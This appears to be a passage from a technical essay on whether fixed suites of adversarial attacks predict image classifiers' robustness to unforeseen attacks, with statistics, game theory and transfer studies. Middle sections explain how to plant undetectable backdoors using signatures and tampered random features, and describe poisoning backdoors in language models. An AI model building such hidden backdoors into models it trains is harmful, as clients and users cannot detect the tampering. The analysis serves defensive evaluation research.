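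ImageNet-UA's rules guard against this trick by requiring defenses to let attackers compute gradients. The example still shows that resistance to a fixed attack can be weak evidence of robustness when nobody knows why the attack failed.

### How many attacks eight similar attacks are worth

Carlini and colleagues give an extreme case of overlapping attacks. The Basic Iterative Method is nearly the same as projected gradient descent, which differs only in starting from a random point, so running both adds little. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticizes the original test of a defense called Sabre for reporting several nearly identical attacks and none adapted to the defense. Even AutoAttack has some duplication, since two of its four attacks are variants of one method, Auto-PGD, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*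 (2026).

A standard formula from statistics shows the cost of similarity. Suppose that a defense's score on each attack differs from its average over all possible attacks for two reasons. One is an effect that all attacks on the same template share, and the other is specific to the attack. Let σ² be the total variance of a score and r the proportion of it that comes from the shared effect, which is also the correlation between any two scores in the suite. The variance of the mean of n scores is then

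$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

Independent scores would give σ²/n. The n correlated scores are therefore worth only

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Survey researchers make the same correction when they interview several people from one household.

The table applies the formula to the eight core attacks, to all nineteen attacks in the 2023 code, and to a hypothetical suite of 100. The values of r are illustrative. Estimating the real value would require several suites, each built on a different template.

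| Attacks in the suite | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 19 | 19 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

At r = 0.5, eight attacks count as fewer than two independent ones. Writing more of them hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Adding a second suite with a different template would help more than adding 92 more attacks to the first.

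At r = 0.5, the standard error for the ℓ2-trained network also rises, from 4.3 points to about 12.9, which is nearly as large as the network's UA2 of 13.9%. The tester can't detect this from the spread of the eight scores, because the shared effect raises or lowers all of them together.

### When a convenience sample is good enough

Defenders of the suite can accept all this and still use it. Attacks that researchers chose for convenience can be informative about other attacks if both exploit the same weaknesses. Similarly, a nurse can draw blood from the easiest vein to reach and get a result that is valid for the rest of the body, because blood mixes.

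There is some reason to expect this. Every attack on the template depends on the pixel gradient, ∇<sub>x′</sub>L. If a defense makes the classifier less sensitive to changes in its input, rather than just hiding the gradient, all of these attacks should become weaker. So should many attacks outside the template that make moderate changes to an image. The argument is much less convincing for a knocked-over stop sign or an image that the attacker chose because the model already misclassifies it.

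The attacks in the suite expose only partly overlapping weaknesses. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a network trained without attacks, keeps 39.1% accuracy under Elastic and 0.0% under JPEG. Evidence about robustness outside the suite has to come from attacks with a different design. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists "a fixed attack suite represents safety" among the field's untested assumptions, but doesn't test it either. The review covers only nine sources, and it gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points in the abstract but 11.2 in the main text.

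Gilmer and colleagues, who did much to show how narrow the usual attacks were, recommended holding out whole families of content-preserving changes during training. They thought this would measure progress more reliably than searching for the worst small ℓp change, though they doubted it would be enough against an intelligent adversary. To test the suite directly, researchers could score a group of defenses on the eight core attacks, then on rotations, stickers and pictures people have made from scratch, and see whether the same defenses do well on both.

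## The case that no finite suite bounds an attacker who adapts

Even if a suite fairly sampled every kind of attack, including stickers and pictures made from scratch, a defense's average score on it could still be a poor guide to security, because an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. He can study the finished defense, try many attacks on a copy of it, and use the one that works best. Computer security researchers therefore doubt that testing against any list of attacks fixed in advance can establish a limit on how well he will do.

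### Who moves first

Let Acc(A, h) be the accuracy of a defense h under an attack A. A suite estimates an average over some distribution 𝒜 of attacks that doesn't depend on h:

$$\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(A,h)\big]$$

An attacker who chooses after seeing the defense brings accuracy down to

$$\min_{A\in G}\mathrm{Acc}(A,h)$$

where G is the collection of all attacks he is able to carry out.

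Suppose a defense has 90% accuracy on each of the eight attacks in a suite and 10% on a ninth attack outside it (these numbers are invented). Its suite score is 90%. If the attacker picked one of the nine at random, expected accuracy would be (8 × 90 + 10)/9, or about 81%. An attacker who can choose will use the ninth, and accuracy will be 10%. A larger suite doesn't fix this. With 99 attacks at 90% and one at 10%, the average is 89.2%, but the attacker can still reduce accuracy to 10%.

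The models that Tramèr and Boneh trained on CIFAR-10 are a real example. The accuracies under rotations and shifts in this table are calculated from the averages they report.

| Attacks used in training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ noise | Accuracy under rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 71% | 9% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0% | 83% |

Suppose these are the only two models and the only two attacks. If the attacker has to commit first, the designer can pick the model that suits the attack. The attacker does best with noise, and accuracy is 71%. If the designer has to commit first, he does best with the noise-trained model, the attacker rotates the images, and accuracy is 9%. The models and attacks are the same in both cases, so moving second is worth 62 points. In general,

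$$\max_h\min_A \mathrm{Acc}(A,h)\;\le\;\min_A\max_h \mathrm{Acc}(A,h)$$

The left side is the accuracy when the designer moves first, as he does whenever he deploys a defense. The right side is the accuracy when the attacks come first, as they do when he tunes his defense on a published suite. A truly held-out suite falls between these cases, since neither the designer nor the suite's author has seen the other's choice.

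An attacker gains little from choosing among attacks if a defense does about equally well against all of them. Tramèr and Boneh's noise-trained model averages 44.9% accuracy over ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker can pick the worse one for each image. A model they trained on both attacks averages 64.1% and drops only to 61.1%, because most images were either safe from both attacks or safe from neither. If that were also true of attacks left out of training, a suite average would be a decent forecast even against an attacker who chooses. This experiment doesn't test that, because the second model had trained on both attacks.

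### Attacks that depend on the defense

If attackers respond to the defense, the distribution of future attacks changes when the designer changes the model h, so it is better written as 𝒜(h) than as a fixed 𝒜. This is an instance of *performative prediction*, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. For example, a spam filter that blocks a certain phrase makes that phrase rarer in later spam. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) writes 𝒟(h) for the joint distribution of inputs and labels after h is deployed, and its definition puts almost no restriction on how 𝒟(h) depends on h.

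A tester who measures accuracy before deployment therefore measures it on the wrong distribution. The calculations for the optimistic view assumed exchangeability, which fails if attackers design later attacks in response to the defense.

Some forecasts are still possible when people respond to a model gradually. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, notes that work on performative prediction assumes a certain smoothness in how people adapt their inputs. Under suitable conditions, a designer who keeps retraining on the newest data will approach a *performatively stable* model, one that fits the data its own deployment produces.

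An attacker who always picks the best attack can switch completely after a small change in the defense. Suppose a defense has 10% accuracy under warps and 11% under snow, so the attacker uses warps. If the designer raises accuracy under warps to 12%, the attacker switches entirely to snow. A designer who retrained only on the latest attack would alternate forever between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table. Training on both attacks at once, as Tramèr and Boneh also did, could end the cycle, but the designer can only do this with attacks he knows about.

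### A classifier that passes a fixed test

The argument so far shows that a suite score *can* be far above the accuracy an attacker will leave. A stronger claim is that for every finite suite there is a defense that passes it and fails nearly everywhere else. If the suite is a stored set of attacked images, this is easy to prove. Let the images be x₁, …, x<sub>N</sub> with correct labels y₁, …, y<sub>N</sub>, and define

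$$g(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x=x_i \text{ for some } i\\ \text{a wrong label} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This classifier is a lookup table that scores 100% on the suite and 0% on everything else. Making the suite bigger hardly helps. Eight attacks on 10,000 photographs produce 80,000 images. A single photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. An attacker who may move each value by up to 32 in either direction can produce up to 65<sup>150,528</sup> versions of that photograph, a number with more than 270,000 digits.

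So a perfect score on a finite set of inputs doesn't logically imply robustness. To infer robustness from the score, you also have to assume something about how the classifier behaves between the tested points. In practice this is a weak objection, because the same is true of ordinary accuracy tests, which people have good reason to trust. The designer has to know the test images to build g. If the tester makes new ones after the designer has finished, g will get almost all of them wrong. Keeping the images secret is therefore a good answer to this counterexample.

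Could a tester who has no fresh inputs catch the cheat by reading the classifier's code? Not always, as Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021), in *Spoofing Generalization*, proved. In their setting, a dishonest company releases some labeled examples together with a model that fits them perfectly. Half the time the model is also right on every other valid input. The other half, it is right on exactly 50% of valid inputs, which is no better than guessing between two labels. The tester has the examples and the full code, and must work out which kind of model he has. No efficient algorithm can do this with more than two-thirds accuracy. ("Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input.)

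The construction uses two cryptographic tools. In a *signature scheme*, only the holder of a secret key can sign messages, but anyone can check a signature. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same length and running time and give the same outputs. Almost every valid input outside the released examples contains a signature the tester has never seen. He can't forge these signatures, so he can't generate such inputs to test, and he can't learn from the scrambled code how the model would respond to them.

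The theorem assumes that both tools exist. Moitra and colleagues also proved a weaker version without unproven assumptions, in which the company can use more computing time than the tester. Both versions apply only when fresh valid inputs are hard to get. The researchers point out that a tester with plenty of new data can simply measure the model's accuracy on it.

### A classifier that no efficient attack can break

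Most of these suites contain attack procedures rather than stored images. Projected gradient descent computes new images for each model it attacks, so a lookup table of old ones doesn't defend against it. A designer could still defeat it with gradient masking, for example by coarsely rounding every pixel value before classification, but this works only against attacks that need a gradient.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a much more general result that covers every efficient attack procedure, including ones nobody has written yet. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering its input. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company then secretly sells customers a service that changes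 a few bits of their applications, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank's classifier always approves them.

They begin with a simple version that anyone who reads the network can detect:

1. The company divides the values in the input into n groups and picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each group.
2. The network checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is even or odd, and compares the answer with the secret bit.
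3. If all n answers match, the network ignores everything else and outputs the sign of one particular input value. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

For any given input, the chance of matching all n secret bits by accident is 2<sup>−n</sup>, which is about one in a million for n = 20. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n like 2,048. Random testing will therefore almost certainly miss the backdoor. But the company can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group, and one more flip lets it choose the output. The drawback for the company is that the secret bits are in the network, so anyone who inspects it can find the backdoor and use it.

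Replacing the parity check with a digital signature removes this difficulty. Let h be the original classifier, which outputs +1 or −1, and divide each input into a main part w, one bit b and a block of bits σ. The backdoored classifier is

$$\tilde h(w,b,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^b & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,b)\\ h(w,b,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The network contains only the public key, which is enough to check signatures but not to make them. To control the output for any input, the company chooses b, signs (w, b) with its secret key and writes the signature into σ. If a signature is n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits.

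Someone with the weights may notice that the network checks signatures, but they cannot efficiently find even one input on which h̃ and h differ, because they would have to forge a signature. Seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help them make new ones. The only assumption is that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

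Suppose h is perfectly robust to changes of this size. Then every input to h̃ has a nearby version that h̃ gets wrong, but no efficient attack will find one, so h̃ will score 100% on any suite of efficient attacks. If h is only partly robust, these attacks can find only errors that h also makes.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from somebody who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method that classifies an input x by the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

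$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here the vectors g<sub>i</sub> and offsets b<sub>i</sub> are random numbers, and training sets only the weights w<sub>i</sub>. The company runs the training exactly as the client asked, on the client's data, and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the classification.

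Telling these random numbers from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. But the construction has practical limits. The key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor. The proof is also limited to simple networks with random first-layer weights. Designers normally train all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor could survive that training.

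### How much these results prove

All of these constructions need a dishonest designer, because nobody builds a signature check into a classifier by accident. The theorems prove that a model can pass a suite and fail elsewhere, which rules out a universal guarantee. They don't show how often honest training produces such a model, and estimating that takes experiments. A suite could still predict robustness well for nearly every defense that people build.

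The backdoor results also don't support replacing fixed suites with adaptive attackers. An expert who spends a year attacking h̃ is no better than a fixed suite at finding the backdoor, unless he can forge signatures. For the same reason, a stranger without the key can't exploit it. If the bank is worried only about strangers, h̃ is as safe as h, and the backdoor doesn't make a good suite score misleading. If the bank is worried about the company that trained the classifier, it needs control over the training, including the random numbers, because no efficient test of inputs and outputs can detect the backdoor.

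Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on how such backdoors can get into a model. Many backdoor attacks work by *poisoning*, in which the attacker adds examples with malicious labels to the training data. Suppose the attacker uses these examples to teach a model a secret rule that decides which inputs trigger the bad behavior. A defender with as many labeled examples of his own can run the same training and learn the same rule. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

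Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy case, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed this rule on new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. In the hard case, the rule depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024, with secret weights. Both sides stayed at chance accuracy of about 50%, even though the attacker's models correctly classified 82–87% of their training examples.

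The theorem helps defenders more than testers, because it assumes the defender is given labeled examples of triggers, and a tester worried about an attack that nobody has seen has none. In a further experiment, Kaneko looked for triggers by running an existing search method on the backdoored model. When the trigger was a set of up to eight secret strings that all had to appear, the search produced examples good enough to recover the rule, though recovery usually took a larger sample. With ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule within the limit of 10,000 examples.

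### Certificates and what they cover

Since tests can't provide a guarantee, some researchers try to prove one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a way for the bank to disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank adds random noise to the input several times and averages the classifier's outputs. The averaged output changes slowly as the input changes, so two inputs that are much closer together than the size σ of the noise must get nearly the same output. This is true of any classifier, even a malicious one. To show that the averaged outputs are still accurate, they also assume that the true answers and the distribution of inputs are smooth. The bank loses more accuracy as σ grows, and a company that knows σ can build a backdoor that uses larger changes to the input.

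Certificates for classifiers have the same limitation. A typical one is a proof that, for a particular input x and radius r,

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|\le r$$

Within that radius it covers every attack, known or unknown, fixed or adaptive, which no suite can do.

Exact proofs of this kind take a lot of computation. In many networks each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit has two states to consider. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that with n such units a solver may have to check 2<sup>n</sup> cases, and that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method solves it in general. The paper describes Reluplex, a solver that puts off considering most of these cases and can verify properties of networks with 300 units, about ten times the previous limit. A network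 of that size has about 10<sup>90</sup> cases in total.

A certificate establishes only that nearby inputs get the same label, not that the label is correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) exploits this with the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are large in total but hard for people to notice. The altered image lands well inside a region that the classifier labels wrongly, so the classifier issues a certificate with a large radius for the wrong label. The paper acknowledges that the certificate is still valid, since small further changes wouldn't alter the label, but warns against treating certificates as a sign that a label is correct.

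Even then, the certificate gives a lower bound on the attacker's change. If the classifier labeled the original image correctly and the altered one incorrectly, the change must be larger than r, because otherwise the label would have stayed the same. This protects people only if changes that large are an obstacle for the attacker, and with stickers or artificial snow they usually aren't.

Publishing the certified radius can help the attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses certificates to guide the search for small harmful changes. Its attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks did, and reduced the median size by more than 10%.

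### Learning without a known perturbation set

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) examines whether a designer can get a guarantee without first listing what the attacker may change. One possible approach is to learn from the attacker, and a capable attacker can help the designer. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that robust learning needs only a small number of examples if there exists an adversary who needs only a few queries.

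A classic argument from learning theory, the *halving algorithm*, shows what kind of guarantee is possible. The designer starts with N candidate classifiers for a task with two labels. He assumes that at least one candidate is right about every input the attacker will ever submit, though he doesn't know which one. He deploys a majority vote. Whenever the attacker fools the vote, at least half of the remaining candidates must have been wrong, and the designer removes them. The perfect candidate is never removed, so

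$$\text{number of successful attacks}\;\le\;\log_2 N$$

With a million candidates, the attacker can succeed at most 19 times, whatever he is allowed to change and however he adapts. But the designer has to detect every success and learn the correct label. The bound also limits only the total, so the very next attack may be one of the 19. For neural networks it is useless in practice. If the candidates are all the possible settings of a network with 25 million 32-bit parameters, the bound, log₂ N, is 800 million successes, and nobody could compute the vote. The guarantee is also for a defense that changes after each failure, while a suite tests a fixed one.

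Another approach is to let the classifier decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that guarantees a low error rate on test inputs and a low rejection rate on inputs from the training distribution. These guarantees hold even if the test inputs look nothing like the training data and the attacker has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system.

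For example, suppose the correct label is "yes" for all numbers in some unknown interval and "no" for the rest. In the training data, 3 and 7 are "yes" and 2 and 8 are "no". Then 5 must be "yes" and 100 must be "no", no matter who submits them or why. The label of 7.5 could be either, so the classifier abstains. An attacker who submits 7.5 repeatedly gets only refusals, not errors.

Their guarantee needs the correct labeling rule to belong to a class with limited *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. For intervals it is 2, because intervals can pick out any subset of two points, but none can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. The algorithm also needs the unlabeled test inputs in advance, and it is efficient only if the designer has a way to find the rule in the class that best fits a set of data. The limit on rejections applies to ordinary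 inputs, so an attacker may still be able to make the classifier reject all of his inputs. This is harmless if he is trying to unlock a stolen phone, but not if a car has to read a road sign he has altered.

Detecting a small change to an image, so that a model can abstain, is nearly as hard as classifying the image correctly despite the change. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. Given a possibly altered image, the classifier searches for any image within ε/2 of it that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. If the attacker changed the original by at most ε/2, the original is within the search range, so the search will find an image. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, where the detector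 accepts only correctly labeled images.

The search is far too slow to be practical, but the conversion is a useful check on published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results would imply a classifier far more robust than any that existed. This is a strong reason to suspect that the original tests missed working attacks.

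## Whether scores carry over from one set of attacks to another

Researchers test whether scores carry over among honestly trained models by scoring many of them on two sets of attacks and checking whether the scores on one set predict the scores on the other.

### 706 models and six new attacks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, ran about 60,700 evaluations on 706 image classifiers, nearly all trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. They looked at two kinds of unfamiliar condition. In 23 of their tests the images changed, for instance to new photographs, drawings or foggy pictures, while the attack stayed the same as in training. In six others the images were ordinary test images and the attack changed. For a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, the six attacks were:

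- a larger ℓ∞ attack, with changes of up to 12
- an ℓ2 attack
- PPGD and LPA, two attacks that limit how different the image looks according to LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's hidden layers
- ReColor, which shifts the image's colors
- StAdv, which warps the image

For each test they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's score in the new condition from its robustness to the attack it trained against. They report R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. R² is 1 if the line predicts every model's score exactly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average each time. Even a high R² leaves room for error, because the line's typical miss is √(1 − R²) times the typical miss from guessing the average. That is about a third as large at an R² of 0.9 and more than half as large at 0.7.

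| What changed | How well robustness to the training attack predicted the new score |
|---|---|
| The images, with the same attack | R² above 0.9 for most of the 23 changes |
| The size or norm of an ℓp attack | R² above 0.7 in every group of models |
| The family, to ReColor | Well |
| The family, to PPGD | Poorly |
| The family, to LPA or StAdv | R² close to 0 for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ |

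In their abstract, Li and colleagues report a strong linear relation between robustness in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and say that this makes prediction possible. The table shows that the relation holds for new images under the old attack and for close relatives of that attack. For new families of attack, they conclude that non-ℓp robustness "cannot be predicted" from ℓp robustness. The abstract's claim is therefore weak evidence about unforeseen attacks, because it rests mostly on results for the old attack on new images.

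R² also depends on which models are in the pool. Li and colleagues trained 519 of the 706 themselves, using only four training methods. When they removed more of the weaker models, R² fell for ReColor and for the change of norm among CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞. A score on one attack easily separates a bad defense from a good one, and a pool with many bad defenses will therefore show a high R². An engineer choosing among good defenses gets less help from it. (Among models trained against ℓ2, removing the weaker ones mostly raised R², because the home-trained and published models followed different lines.)

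Individual models can be very far from the line. Here are four of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Robust accuracy, training attack | Mean over the six new attacks | Rank on the training attack | Rank in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with extra images from a diffusion model | 70.7% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| Adaptive smoothing, which combines two networks | 69.5% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
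| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 53.5% | 27.8% | 72 | 89 |

The last two models have the same network design and almost the same robustness to the attack they trained on, but differ by 18 points on the new attacks. One uses hypersphere embedding, which rescales a network's features and weights so that only the angles between them matter. This gave no advantage on altered images, where the two models scored 32.4% and 32.0%, so the jump from 70th to 3rd comes entirely from the new attacks.

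The attacks may have missed some errors. Li and colleagues compared their fast ℓp attack with AutoAttack on the public models and found an average gap of only 0.16 points. But they ran the four non-ℓp attacks at settings from earlier papers, and those attacks could work badly against a method that changes how a network computes its outputs. The 46.2% is therefore less certain than the 53.8%.

Improvements against the training attack can also stop carrying over to new attacks. In one series of CIFAR-10 models, increasing the network from 36 million to 415 million parameters raised robust accuracy on the training attack from 60.9% to 64.8%, but the mean over the six new attacks rose only from 33.6% to 33.9%.

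Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness to its training attack. They predicted that it would average 52% over the six new attacks if trained against ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, and 35% if trained against ℓ2. These figures are rough because the best real ℓ∞-trained model had only 70.7% robustness to its training attack, and the lines for several attacks fit poorly. Hypersphere embedding already scores 16 points above the score predicted for it, so 52% isn't an upper limit for every method.

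### When training harder makes other attacks worse

Kang and colleagues found a case where scores on one attack rose while scores on others fell. They trained versions of one network against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size, then tested each version on ℓ∞ attacks and on their six held-out attacks, whose average score they call mUAR.

| Largest ℓ∞ change in training | Accuracy on clean images | Score against ℓ∞ | mUAR |
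|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise as the training size increases to 4. Increasing it from 8 to 32 raises the ℓ∞ score from 82.6 to 88.1 but cuts mUAR from 42.2 to 31.8, barely above the mUAR of the most weakly trained version. A designer who chose the training size by ℓ∞ score would pick 16, where mUAR is almost five points lower than at 4.

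Kang and colleagues think the network starts to fit ℓ∞ noise at the expense of everything else. Falling accuracy on clean images is not a sufficient explanation, because when they quadrupled the size of the ℓ2 changes used in training from 1,200 to 4,800, clean accuracy fell even more, from 82.3% to 68.3%, but mUAR rose from 46.8 to 50.5.

The ℓ∞ score predicts mUAR with an R² of only 0.12 across the six ℓ∞-trained versions in the table (calculated from the published scores), while the ℓ2 score predicts it with an R² above 0.99 across the six ℓ2-trained versions. Each group contains a single network trained at six strengths, so neither number would hold for defenses in general. They do show that the attack used to produce a score can affect how well it carries over. The six held-out attacks also included ℓ1, which is closely related to ℓ2.

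Training on more attacks didn't solve the problem. Kang and colleagues trained networks against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, which took twice as much compute as ℓ2 alone, and the best mUAR rose from 50.7 to 50.9. Training on one unusual family can be even worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, a model trained against StAdv warps had 0.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise. It averaged 9.5% over the four non-ℓp attacks, even though StAdv was one of them.

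### High suite scores without ℓ∞ robustness

A model with no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks can also score higher on a suite than a model trained against them. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had never trained on attacks. Its accuracy under a small ℓ∞ attack was 0.0%, but its UA2, the average accuracy over the eight core attacks of the 2023 suite, was 19.2%. A ResNet-50 (an older and smaller design) trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 38.9% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and a UA2 of 10.0%.

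Gradient masking is a less likely explanation here than for DINOv2, because plain projected gradient descent was enough to reduce ConvNeXt-V2-large's score to zero under the ℓ∞ attack.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two networks also differ in size, design and training data. When Kaufmann and colleagues looked only at adversarially trained models, ℓp robustness did correlate with UA2. A related network, ConvNeXt-base, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, had 58.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and a UA2 of 22.3%, slightly above that of ConvNeXt-V2-large.

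The two averages are similar, but the results under individual attacks are very different. ConvNeXt-V2-large did better under five of the eight attacks, including Kaleidoscope (16.1% against 2.5%). It did worse under Wood and much worse under Snow (4.0% against 30.2%) and JPEG (0.0% against 39.0%). The model a tester prefers therefore depends on which attacks are in the suite.

JPEG is the attack most like ℓ∞ noise, since it makes the same kind of limited changes to the compressed image. All four models that scored 0.0% under the ℓ∞ attack in the main results also scored 0.0% under JPEG. For these models, the ℓ∞ score was a good predictor of robustness to JPEG but a misleading one for the suite as a whole.

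### Predicting four newer attacks from four older ones

Four of the eight core attacks, JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor, had earlier versions in the 2019 suite. The other four, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel, first appeared in 2023. This split allows a simple test, which neither paper ran, of whether accuracy on the older attacks predicts accuracy on the newer ones. The table shows the average accuracy on each group for ten models, calculated from the results Kaufmann and colleagues report.

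| Model | Four older attacks | Four newer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 25.3% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞-trained | 26.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞-trained | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Swin-base | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix augmentation | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 8.9% | 11.1% |
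| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 17.4% | 10.4% |

Across all ten models, scores on the older attacks predict scores on the newer ones fairly well, with an R² of 0.64. A model's average scores on the two sets differ by a mean of 4.6 points, and by 11 points for the ℓ∞-trained ViT-base. This is some support for the optimistic view that scores carry over.

However, most of the predictive power comes from the weak models. Without the four ResNet-50s, R² falls to 0.10. A tester using the older attacks in 2019 would have learned that the six newer networks were generally more robust than a plain ResNet-50, but hardly anything about which of the six to choose. Leaving out DINOv2, whose scores are doubtful, changes little. R² is then 0.66 for the remaining nine models and 0.05 for the five that aren't ResNet-50s. These figures are rough because there are so few models, and Kaufmann and colleagues picked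 several of the models because they scored well.

The test is also an easy one, because all eight attacks share a template. Attacks by strangers would probably be harder to predict.

Both studies recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training as a baseline for unforeseen attacks, but in 2023 the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 did better only on the older attacks. On the four newer ones it scored 10.4%, slightly below the ℓ∞-trained model's 11.1%. Its overall UA2 was higher, at 13.9% against 10.0%, but JPEG alone accounts for that lead. The ℓ2-trained model kept 39.7% accuracy on JPEG, and the ℓ∞-trained model kept 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks the two models average 10.2% and 10.4%. The higher overall score therefore seems to be weak evidence that the 2019 suite predicted robustness to the newer attacks.

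### A condition for carrying over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when a defense trained against one attack should withstand another. They divided a classifier f into two parts. The feature extractor h turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer g turns those numbers into an answer. They then measured how far an attack can move the features:

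$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|\Big]$$

Here N(x) is the attack's perturbation set for image x. V, the *variation* of the features, is the largest distance between the features of any two images in N(x), averaged over the original images x.

Let S be the perturbation set of the known attack, and T a larger set that contains S and the unforeseen attack. Suppose the output of g changes at most σ times as much as the features, and the loss changes at most ρ times as much as the output. If L<sub>S</sub> and L<sub>T</sub> are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

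$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The photograph of the swan and the most damaging version of it in T are both in T, so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition of V, and their losses differ by at most ρσ times that maximum. An attacker limited to S can leave the photograph unchanged, so the worst-case loss under S is at least the loss on the original. Averaging over images gives the bound.

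If an attack such as snow doesn't permit every change in S, T can be the union of S and the changes snow does permit. An attacker limited to snow can do no more damage than one who can choose any change in T.

The right-hand side still contains T, which the designer doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore need a condition that links the two attacks. There must be an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, such that

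$$V(h,T)\;\le\;s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor that training could produce. If this holds, a designer who makes the features steady under the known attack also limits how far the unforeseen attack can move them. Their method, *variation regularization*, does this by adding a penalty to adversarial training. It minimizes L<sub>S</sub>(f) + λV(h, S), where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

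The condition would be easy to meet if the features were a linear function of the pixels. If the known attack can change each pixel value by up to 8, two images in its perturbation set can differ by up to 16 in each value. Any two images differ by at most 255, about 16 times as much. Ignoring pixels that are already close to black or white, no attack could then move the features more than about 16 times as far as the known attack does. The condition would hold for every attack, including snow and stickers, with s(v) = 16v, but that bound may be too loose to guarantee any useful accuracy.

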